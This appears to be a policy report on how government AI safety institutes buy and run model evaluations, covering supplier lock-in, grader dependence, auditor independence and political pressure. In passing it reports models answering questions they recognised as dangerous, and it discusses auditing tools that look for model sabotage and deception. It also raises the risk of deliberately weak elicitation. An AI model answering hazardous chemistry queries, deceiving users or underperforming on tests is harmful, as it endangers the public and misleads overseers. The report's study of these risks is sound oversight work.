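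The two sides divided the work much as AISI and Deloitte did. The government chose chemistry, and its experts helped decide what the test should cover and how to classify the questions. Scale brought in chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, to write 600 questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed the questions. A legitimate researcher might ask any of them, but the answers could also help somebody do harm. Scale has held the questions back because, as its head of policy told FedScoop, models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely.

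Scale ran more than 30 models on the test. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best model about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. Their ratings of each question's danger agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

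The 16-point improvement is the most useful result for a government, but it may not apply to novices. Sehwag told FedScoop that Scale wanted to study how much a novice could gain, yet the participants had chemistry degrees. A real beginner might gain more, because they start with less knowledge, or gain less, because they don't know enough to use the answers. The best models also did much better alone than the graduates did with help, perhaps because the graduates worked with a weaker model or ignored good advice. If so, 16 points may underestimate what a model could add.

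Twenty months is also a long time for a test of this kind. Zero Energy took five, even though it required a working network. The comparison slightly favours AISI, which already had experience with SpecterOps, while Scale and the American centre first had to work out what to do together. A second test would probably be faster. The best models still get a third of DualChem's questions wrong, so it can still measure some improvement, though the history of cyber tests suggests that this may not last long.

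The centre's other arrangement is a standing list of suppliers. In April 2025, NIST published a tender, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, for help "on an as needed basis". NIST would sign basic ordering agreements with the winners, which settle the general terms before any order is placed. It warned bidders that it could not award anything until the work had passed the Trump administration's cost-cutting review.

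In August 2025, NIST chose five suppliers: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science (NIST, 2025). The agreements lasted a year, and NIST could extend them by a year up to four times. Having several suppliers is a reasonable defence against the fundamental transformation that Williamson described, because if one becomes expensive or careless after its first order, four others have already agreed to the government's terms. DSIT's list of approved AI suppliers works similarly but includes many more firms.

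An ordering agreement does not commit NIST to buy anything. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* records a single order to SecureBio, for $331,800, in October 2025, which is 11% of the $3 million ceiling. A supplier will not keep a team of biologists waiting for orders that may never come, so by the time the government places an order, the firms on its list may have assigned their best people to other clients.

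## How does a government become locked in to a supplier of tests?

NIST can choose any of five firms for its next chemistry or biology test, but it will probably stay with the firm it used last if switching would mean losing old results, rewriting software or retraining staff. Buyers rarely choose this kind of dependence. They leave something out of a contract because it seems unimportant, and learn years later how much they needed it. The Pentagon did this on a huge scale with the F-35 fighter.

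### What the Pentagon did not get with the F-35

To repair an aircraft without its manufacturer, a government needs technical data, such as engineering drawings and repair instructions, and the legal right to use that data and share it with other firms. The US government has unlimited rights to data on anything developed entirely with its money, and narrower rights to data on what contractors developed with their own. The law also gives it unlimited rights to the data it needs for maintenance, except detailed manufacturing data. Some repairs require that detailed data, so officials and contractors argue about what the exception covers.

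GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) describes the results for the F-35, which Lockheed Martin builds. Military maintainers cannot fix serious corrosion without contractors, and there are too few contractors to do the work quickly. The data that the programme formally receives are often out of date, so it pays for access to the contractor's computer systems to get current versions. An earlier GAO study, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that military depots could repair only 44 of the aircraft's 68 core components. GAO blamed low funding priority, reliance on contractors and missing technical data.

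The F-35's problem is common. When the Pentagon surveyed more than 200 programmes, half reported that missing data or rights had obstructed competition or in-house repairs. Most could not solve the problem, and nearly half thought the price of the missing data was unreasonable.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time an American F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. Missing data cannot explain the whole decline, because spare parts were also short and the programme paid contractors bonuses for performance that did not match what the armed services needed. But without the data, the government could not easily maintain the aircraft itself or hire someone else to do it. The programme office now plans to spend $13.7 billion more by 2031 than it had intended, partly to reduce its reliance on contractors.

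GAO recommended in 2014 that the F-35 programme write an intellectual property strategy, and the programme released one in July 2025. In between, officials tried to use new orders as leverage to get data rights. Defense Daily's *F-35 Program and Lockheed Martin Look for Way Forward on Data Rights* describes talks over wording for one production contract, and its *Expansion of Government Data Rights Possible in F-35 Performance-Based Logistics Contract* describes hopes of getting more data through a five-year maintenance deal. In 2023 GAO also recommended that the Pentagon work out what intellectual property the Navy and Air Force would need to take over more of the maintenance, and in March 2026 it still rated that recommendation as partially addressed.

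On 22 October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed a ten-year framework that guarantees at least 850 more F-35s for the US (Scanlon, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*, 2026). Congress still has to approve and fund it. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Finalizes 10-Year F-35 Deal* (2026), which draws on the Pentagon's announcement, lists spare parts, modification kits and maintenance but does not mention technical data. If the deal does leave the data out, the Pentagon has given up one of its best sources of leverage, because officials told GAO they have few good options once production ends. The F/A-18 programme bought a full data package along with its final order of aircraft.

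### How it happens with tests

A safety institute is unlikely to depend on any single test for long, because a cyber range may be useless within a year, whereas a fighter jet flies for decades. The risk of lock-in comes from what the institute carries over from one test to the next.

The most familiar cause of lock-in is a lack of rights to the test. Unless the contract settles ownership, an institute may be allowed to run a test but not to repair it, share it with another country's institute or hire a different firm to update it. The contract needs to cover the test questions as carefully as the software, because a supplier that keeps the rights to them could sell them to an AI developer. But buying every right is expensive, and GAO found that asking for too many can put firms off bidding.

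An institute also has to keep track of the rights it has bought, or it may think it depends on a supplier more than it does. The F-15 programme made this mistake until a tool the US Air Force built to search old contracts showed that the government already had full rights to a part that was causing problems.

Log formats are an easily overlooked source of lock-in. A log records every prompt, reply and command in a test. An institute might discover that its grader has been marking partly successful break-ins as failures, and want to re-mark two years of results. If only the supplier's software can read the logs, the institute has to pay the supplier or leave the errors in place. Inspect's logs avoid this problem because its code is open.

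A supplier may also run the whole test on its own computers. OpenAI's Evals service let customers define tests and graders and run them on its platform. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the service on 30 November, after making it read-only for existing users a month earlier, and recommended moving to another tool, Promptfoo. Six months may be enough for a company, but a government could use up the whole notice period choosing a replacement. DSIT took six months just to get from tender to award on its second Deloitte contract.

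Changing tests also breaks the record of past results. If last year's model scored 40% on the old test and this year's scores 60% on the new one, nobody can tell whether models have improved. The usual solution is to run some of the same models on both tests. This works badly if the old test has become too easy, because today's models all score near the top of it. The institute then needs older models that fail some tasks on both tests, but developers retire older models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open-weight models are better for this purpose because the institute can download them and run them for as long as it likes.

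Contracts don't cover everything a supplier knows. When a hydraulic motor broke on a crane aboard one of the US Navy's Littoral Combat Ships, the repair contractor would not replace it unless the motor's manufacturer was present. The ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. A cyber range can have the same problem. Its code shows how each machine behaves, but may not show which weaknesses the designers left in on purpose and which they missed.

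### Graders that run on someone else's model

Language models grade many open-ended tests, and auditing agents such as Petri use one model to probe another. If the institute has to change the model behind a grader, every score may shift even if the test and the model under test stay the same. A new grader that is slightly less likely to count a chemistry answer as dangerous can make the next chatbot look safer than the last.

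If a test uses a developer's model to grade answers, the developer decides when to retire that model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it gave only three for GPT-4.1 and can give as little as two weeks for a preview model. A developer could also tighten the model's safeguards, so that it starts refusing to grade answers about nerve agents that it used to accept.

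Governments can cause the same disruption. In early 2026 the US government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls a "very public breakup". An agency whose graders ran on Claude would have had to replace them, even if they graded accurately.

An institute can run an open-weight grader on its own machines, though that grader may be less accurate than the best closed models. It can also keep a few hundred answers that experts have marked by hand, and check every new grader against them. If each answer takes an expert 20 minutes, marking 300 takes 100 hours. The institute can then measure how much a new grader changes the scores, and either correct for the difference or choose another grader.

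### What the remedies cost

A government can avoid lock-in most cheaply before it signs the contract, while several firms still want the work. When the US Army bought a new gun system for its Stryker vehicle, it gave bidders credit for offering more data rights, and it got a comprehensive data package. It had tried and failed to get unlimited data rights for the vehicle itself, and in 2024 it gave the manufacturer a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without a competition.

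Open interfaces allow a buyer to replace one part of a system without replacing the rest. American law requires major weapon programmes that passed their early approval stages after 1 January 2019 to use a "modular open system approach" as far as practicable. Engineers divide the system into modules and define how they connect, so a different firm can supply the next version of any module. This takes extra design work at the start, and the boundaries between modules may turn out to be in the wrong places. GAO concluded in January 2025 that the Pentagon needed to plan better to get the benefits. Safety institutes have an easier task because Inspect already provides a free interface, which DSIT's range contracts required. The interface makes it easier to plug in a new range, but a new firm would still have to work out how to repair the old one.

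Under government-purpose rights, the government may use the work and give it to other contractors for government projects, while the supplier keeps the right to sell it commercially. The US government usually gets these rights in defence contracts when both sides have paid for development, and they normally become unlimited after five years. Suppliers charge less for this arrangement than for giving up all their rights. But commercial sales are the main danger for a secret test, so the institute would also need to ban them until it retires the test.

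With escrow, an independent company holds the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The fee is usually small compared with the price of the software, but the code is only useful if someone outside the supplier can make it work, so somebody should periodically try rebuilding the product from it. Escrow doesn't protect against a supplier that stays in business and raises its prices. It also creates another place from which a secret test could leak. An institute that receives the complete test on delivery probably doesn't need escrow.

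Short contracts give the institute more chances to leave, but they discourage the supplier from investing in anything that only this customer wants. They also take up staff time. If a test lasts a year and each competition takes six months, the institute will be running a competition half the time.

The institute can also keep enough engineers to rerun a test without the supplier. It has to pay their salaries every year, even if nothing goes wrong, but rerunning a test alone also shows whether its rights and documents are good enough. It need not rerun every test. On the F/A-18 programme, two people checked 5% of the documents in each delivery and sent the whole delivery back if they found an error. They rejected about 80% of deliveries because the contractor had marked documents with improper restrictions.

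### One supplier or two?

Suppose an institute needs a new cyber range every year for three years, because models keep solving the old one. A capable firm would build each range for £1 million, roughly what DSIT paid SpecterOps. Changing firms costs the institute another £300,000 for security checks on new people, staff time to learn a new network, and runs that link the old results to the new ones.

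With one supplier, competition sets the price only in the first year. After that, the supplier can ask for up to £1.3 million before the institute would save money by leaving. If the supplier and the institute split the £300,000 evenly instead, the price is £1.15 million.

With two suppliers, the institute buys the range from one and pays the other £150,000 a year to run it, check it and stay familiar with the institute's software. Either firm could then build the next range at little extra cost to the institute, so competition keeps the price at £1 million.

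| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier that charges the most it can | £1,000,000 | £1,300,000 | £1,300,000 | £3,600,000 |
| One supplier that splits the difference | £1,000,000 | £1,150,000 | £1,150,000 | £3,300,000 |
| Two suppliers | £1,150,000 | £1,150,000 | £1,150,000 | £3,450,000 |

The second supplier saves money only if the first would otherwise add more than three quarters of the switching cost to its price. That is possible, but a firm that wants more government work has a reason to charge less.

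The better argument for a second supplier is that the first might fail. It could go bankrupt, lose its best engineers to an AI company or leak the test. Suppose a failure would cost the institute £500,000 in rushed replacement work and idle staff, and a second supplier would prevent this. If the chance of failure is 10% a year, the expected loss over three years is £150,000, so two suppliers would cost the same as one that splits the difference. If the risk is higher, the institute should pay for the second supplier. These figures leave out the models that the institute could not test while waiting for a replacement.

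If open interfaces cut the cost of switching from £300,000 to £100,000, a single supplier could charge at most £3.2 million over three years, which is £250,000 less than using two suppliers would cost. An institute with good interfaces therefore has less need for a second supplier, at least on price.

The example assumes that two capable firms exist, which may not be true for chemistry or biology. Hiring two also means more people know what is in a secret test. And if the same two firms bid against each other every year, they may learn that neither has to offer a low price.

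### Do the American rules on buying AI cover tests?

The US government has written rules against lock-in for AI, but mainly for agencies that buy AI to use in their own work. The most important are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which the White House budget office sent to agencies in April 2025. It tells agencies to put protections against lock-in into their contracts, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear pricing, and rights to code that the supplier writes under the contract. Agencies that test independently must use data that the supplier should not be able to see, and suppliers must give them enough access and time for the tests. These rules apply to tenders issued from 30 September 2025, but not to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

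Some evaluation tools could fall under the memo, because it counts software whose main purpose is researching AI as an AI system. But Vought excludes work on AI testing methods that the public or the whole government will use, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Most AI that agencies buy for research is also exempt. A hospital agency that buys software to check its own chatbot would probably have to follow the memo, but most of what the US centre buys to test frontier models would probably be exempt.

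The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies use, added its own AI acquisition policy in October 2026. The policy took effect on 19 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. It covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government may run automated assessments of the model and can suspend its use at any time, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The supplier must report within seven days any change that makes the model noticeably less accurate or weakens its guardrails.

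The clause requires the supplier to make reasonable efforts, before replacing a model, to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days after a major change and 15 after a minor one. Zava points out that this is not a guarantee. If the supplier is reselling another company's model and that company retires it, the supplier only has to tell the government within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement.

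The clause would cover an automated grader that an agency buys through GSA and uses on its own test content. It would usually not cover a contractor that marks the answers with a model in-house and delivers only the scores. The government could then find it hard to notice a change in the grader. Alston & Bird noted that GSA meant the June draft for its own government-wide contracts. NIST itself signed the agreements with its five test suppliers, so the clause would not automatically apply to those agreements.

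Neither set of rules helps an institute that wants to test a model before release, because the institute isn't buying the model. A federal office that buys an ordinary chatbot has a contractual right to test it, but the US centre needs the developer's agreement to test a far more dangerous system.

### Locked in to your own system

An institute that builds all its own tools can still become locked in to them. No contract comes up for renewal, so nobody has to ask whether a better tool exists, and the people best able to judge are usually those who built the current one. The tool gradually takes longer to update, and staff start writing the tests it can run instead of the tests they need.

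The Pentagon's manual for managing technical data, for example, dates from 1993 and does not encourage the use of modern software. Officials expected to replace it by July 2025 but had not published the new version by September. The Air Force has a tool that helped the F-15 programme, but in February 2025 only the team that built it could use it, because it helped everybody and no single programme wanted to pay for it.

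A safety institute can also become attached to its old tests. AISI's token limit on its short cyber tasks is reasonable as long as AISI also publishes results without the limit, but an institute with less money might keep only its existing series.

Apollo Research avoided the problem by running a three-month trial of a rival to its own framework. An institute could run a smaller trial each year by asking an engineer who did not build its system to run one real test on the best alternative. It should ignore what it has already spent and compare the future cost of keeping the system with the cost of moving. The cost of moving away from Inspect is growing. If a better framework appeared, AISI would need to get more than 200 ready-made tests converted, and the other governments that adopted Inspect on its advice would have to decide whether to move as well.

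## How independent are in-house, vendor and developer-built tests?

A safety institute that can easily change suppliers may still get biased results, because all the available suppliers may depend on the companies whose models they test. Financial auditors and the firms that certify food or factories face the same conflict of interest. Most of the evidence about its effects comes from scandals, which reveal little about ordinary audits, but economists have studied it in a randomised trial in India.

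### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants that were likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false readings.

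Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

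Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
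3. Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower ones would have attracted attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the pollution they reported was 50–70% higher. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues still found the difference when they compared each firm's audits under the two systems,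 so the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system, with most of the fall at the dirtiest ones. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk of severe punishment.

The trial cannot show which of the four parts caused the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win customers. And random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Higher pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the average fee rose by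 21,000 rupees but doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to a negligent auditor's costs.

A safety institute could copy most of this, but the repeat visits would work less well. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. If two teams both fail to get an AI model to break into a network, the model may still be able to do it, because they may have made the same mistakes. The checkers therefore need to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people they check.

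Penalties need to be larger when checks are less likely to expose poor work. Suppose an auditor can save £50,000 by cutting corners on elicitation, and an institute checks one audit in five. If a check always exposed poor work, the penalty would have to exceed £250,000 for the auditor to be better off doing the job properly. If a check exposed it only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed £500,000. Few small evaluation firms could pay such a fine, although losing future government work might cost them as much.

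### Who else pays the suppliers?

AISI and the US centre choose their own suppliers, which removes much of what went wrong in Gujarat. The remaining problem is that many of these firms also work for AI developers or have new owners.

| Supplier | Work for a safety institute | Other clients and owners |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Cyber tests and advice for AISI | Tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic |
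| SpecterOps | Cyber ranges for AISI | Partner in OpenAI's cyber programme since June 2026 |
| Hack The Box | Cyber range for AISI | Mainly sells security training |
| Scale AI | DualChem, with the US centre | Sells training data to AI developers; Meta owns 49% |
| Faculty | Threat models for AISI | Accenture, a consultancy that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to buy it in January 2026 |

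Scale signed its agreement with the US centre in February 2025. In June, while that work was under way, Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The government was therefore writing a chemistry test with a company partly owned by Meta, whose models such a test might examine. Meta's shares carry no votes, and Scale said that it remained independent and would not give Meta other customers' data.

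Leaked questions are probably a bigger worry than unreliable scores. The American centre can rerun DualChem if it doubts a score, but it would struggle to detect that someone at a developer had seen the 600 questions. A contract could reduce the risk by requiring the supplier to announce a change of ownership, list everyone with access to the test, and let the government keep a complete copy if it ends the contract. The government is less able to insist on such terms when it isn't paying, as with Scale.

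OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, a testing tool that it later recommended to customers of a service it was closing. Promptfoo's code is open, so anyone can look for signs that it favours OpenAI's models. But OpenAI now decides which features Promptfoo's engineers work on, and a tester who used the tool to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's would have to explain why they chose it.

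Suppliers have a reasonable case for working with developers. A firm that tests unreleased models for OpenAI learns how the newest systems fail, which it could not learn from an occasional government contract. Developers' money also pays for specialists whom a seven-week contract with AISI could not support. And a firm that depends on its credibility could lose a lot if it were caught lying.

The argument about reputation is the weakest. In Gujarat, auditors had reputations too, but the plants chose their own auditors and wanted lenient ones. Reputation encourages honesty only when the customer wants the truth. A safety institute does want the truth, but a supplier that earns ten times as much from developers will worry more about its reputation with them.

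How much a vendor's ties to a developer matter depends on what AISI buys. SpecterOps would struggle to build a cyber range that favours OpenAI, since AISI runs the models and every model faces the same network, though it could leak the range. Irregular could do more harm if AISI asked it to get the best performance out of an OpenAI model, because nobody would notice if it tried slightly less hard.

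Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor. They also want a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. An institute could easily require disclosure in its next tender. Waiting periods are harder to impose in a field with so few specialists, because evaluators want to hire people who have just left developers' safety teams.

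### Tests that the developers wrote

Developers have also published their own tests. OpenAI released MLE-bench, which uses 75 Kaggle competitions to measure skill at machine learning engineering, and HealthBench, which grades answers about health using doctors' rubrics. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which AISI has used to look for sabotage. In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, on 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 performed best.

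That result may well be correct, but a developer can look good on its own test without falsifying anything. It chooses which behaviour to measure, and it naturally chooses problems it has thought about and probably trained its models to avoid. It can also see the scores before deciding whether to publish. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked.

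A public body can read Petri's code, replace Anthropic's scenarios with its own and change the model that scores the conversations. The scoring model is the hardest part to check because reading its code would not reveal its biases. Suppose models from companies A and B each deceive the user in 50 of 1,000 conversations. If the scoring model misses 10% of A's deceptions but only 4% of B's, it will count 45 for A and 48 for B, and A will wrongly look slightly safer.

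An institute would need about 280 deceptive conversations from each company to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. If one conversation in 20 is deceptive, people would have to read about 5,600 from each company to find that many. Instructing or training each model to deceive would be much cheaper, although the resulting deceptions may be easier to spot than those that arise on their own. The institute could also score every conversation with models from two companies and have people read only those on which the models disagree, but this would miss any deception that neither model detects.

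Anthropic's handover of Petri to Meridian Labs makes future versions more independent, because Meridian now decides what goes into them. The handover matters less to an institute that already writes its own scenarios. A developer has more influence over tests that outsiders cannot rerun, such as those that use an unreleased model or its private data.

### Access to the model

Developers can affect the result even when an institute writes, runs and scores the test. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually grant private access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and companies can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. If a company allows one week of testing when the institute wanted four, a low score may reflect the shortage of time.

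Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale by how much auditors must take on trust. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically possible. So even in the best audit now possible, an institute has to assume that the company is broadly honest, for example about whether the model it supplies is the one it plans to release.

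The Gujarat plants had a similar advantage, because they knew the dates of the auditors' visits and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. An institute can't inspect an unreleased model unannounced, but it could open an ordinary customer account after the release, repeat some of its tests and compare the results. The public version usually has safeguards that the test version lacked, so the comparison would work best on tasks that the safeguards don't block.

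In the United States, access still depends on agreements with developers. The centre signed its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some leading companies. By May 2026 the centre had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the earlier ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

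The EU goes a little further. Under its code of practice, companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" are supposed to give outside evaluators free access, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Free access removes a cost that could keep out small testers, but companies could still give testers different models or different amounts of time.

Governments can also press companies that have no duty to cooperate. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) described as effectively taking them off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they returned. The following month, OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google said it had provided a cyber model in advance. Companies may have had good reasons to cooperate anyway, but after June they knew what the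 government could do if they refused. This pressure gives officials better access than the agreements alone would, but it also makes a company's willingness to be tested depend on its relations with the administration.

### Independence from ministers

An in-house test avoids most commercial conflicts of interest because the people running it don't need the developer's business, but they may not be independent of the government.

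Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government communications, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not allow the section to be used to create compulsory licensing or approval.

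A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the US centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies put the order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The centre could still test models for the government. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

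The government has a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, and published tests soon end up in training data. AISI also keeps its best test content private. But a government can keep a test private and still publish the result, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made roughly this argument in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He accepted the security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and said the centre had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

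Since June, the centre has published at least one assessment, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Nobody has shown that officials meant to publish bad news only about foreign models, and a Chinese open-weight model may raise fewer security concerns because anyone can download and test it. But an institute can mislead people by leaving things out, even if everything it publishes is accurate. A reader who sees careful reports on DeepSeek and GLM but nothing recent on American systems may conclude that the American systems are safer.

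Other critics focused on the order. The Congressional Research Service warned that testing would have gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly or if the review period was too short. It added that storing so many sensitive details in federal systems could attract spies and criminals. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures on their own.

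The NSA also has its own interest in what the tests find. The Congressional Research Service says the review period gives agencies time to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling security agencies to work with companies to make the best models widely available to agency staff. An agency that hopes to use a model's hacking ability may be slower to warn the public about it and faster to ask for access. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director expressed this wish in August but did not say which companies were taking part.

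The administration finished its testing framework in August and decided to show it only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Researchers, allied governments and the public therefore don't know the rules under which those companies are tested. A critic quoted in Fortune objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

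In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters reported that a White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent. According to ABC News, critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because closer White House involvement can bring the centre a larger budget and also let officials read its reports before anyone else.

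The centre was in a weak position to resist. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been its acting director since then.

AISI has been more stable, but it also sits inside a department with other aims. In February 2025, the department renamed the institute and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. AISI has since published unwelcome findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is encouraging but limited evidence of its independence, because outsiders wouldn't know if a minister had delayed a report.

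### Would a different payer or chooser help?

The Gujarat trial is the main reason to take seriously the proposals for changing how auditors get work. It also makes the differences between them clearer than their supporters usually do.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes licensed private verifiers like those that Kalkar and colleagues discuss. Companies that opt in earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. This closely resembles Gujarat's old system, in which plants chose among auditors whose certificates the regulator could withdraw. Nearly a third of audits still contained false readings. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but competent ones still need to please the companies that choose them.

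The risk would be greater if the legal certainty included protection from lawsuits, because a company could use a lenient auditor's approval as a defence when its model harmed somebody. Supporters could reply that a lenient auditor would lose its licence. That reply depends on a public body repeating some of the audits, which someone would have to pay for.

A pooled fund changes who pays. One plan in Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool money. The plan is modelled on the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute (not Meridian Labs) initially ran. Assessors would need good security and a record of attacking models to find weaknesses. These requirements are sensible, but most firms with such a record got it by working for the developers, so the fund might mainly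 support firms that already have ties to them.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) combines more parts of the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could not choose lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. The clearinghouse would still need to set fees that cover proper elicitation and have a sample of the work repeated. An institute's own staff could repeat it, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The colleges suited the job because they never competed with the auditors for the same plants.

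Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose between. In its second year, the Gujarat trial had 27 firms for the 233 plants in the new system. If only two firms in a country can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, a developer has an even chance of guessing which one it will get, and each firm knows it will soon audit the same developer again. A firm could also earn £200,000 from the clearinghouse for auditing a developer and £2 million from that developer for advice. Central payment would then do little to reduce the developer's influence unless the rules also limited the firm's other work.

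A more serious weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, so the audits would tend to cover the developers that need them least. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and a plant that didn't file a report could lose its water and electricity. Even so, about three plants in ten didn't file one in a typical year, some because they thought the rules didn't apply to them.

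Only legislators can make testing mandatory. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require testing of certain models before deployment. It also listed a draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would set out security testing and assessment frameworks for frontier models. If testing were mandatory, it would matter much less that fees are voluntary, but Congress would still have to decide who chooses the tester.

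A clearinghouse would give less protection from politicians because it would itself be federal. A president who can tell the US centre to stop publishing could also put pressure on whoever accredits and assigns the auditors. This weakens the Federation of American Scientists' case for giving private auditors more of the work, which it argues is needed because recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral oversight by independent federal agencies.

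Congress could require publication by law, with a classified annex for dangerous details. The Pentagon's test office has a similar duty to report to lawmakers every year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still removed about half of its staff, but Congress continues to receive the report and can see when it becomes less detailed.

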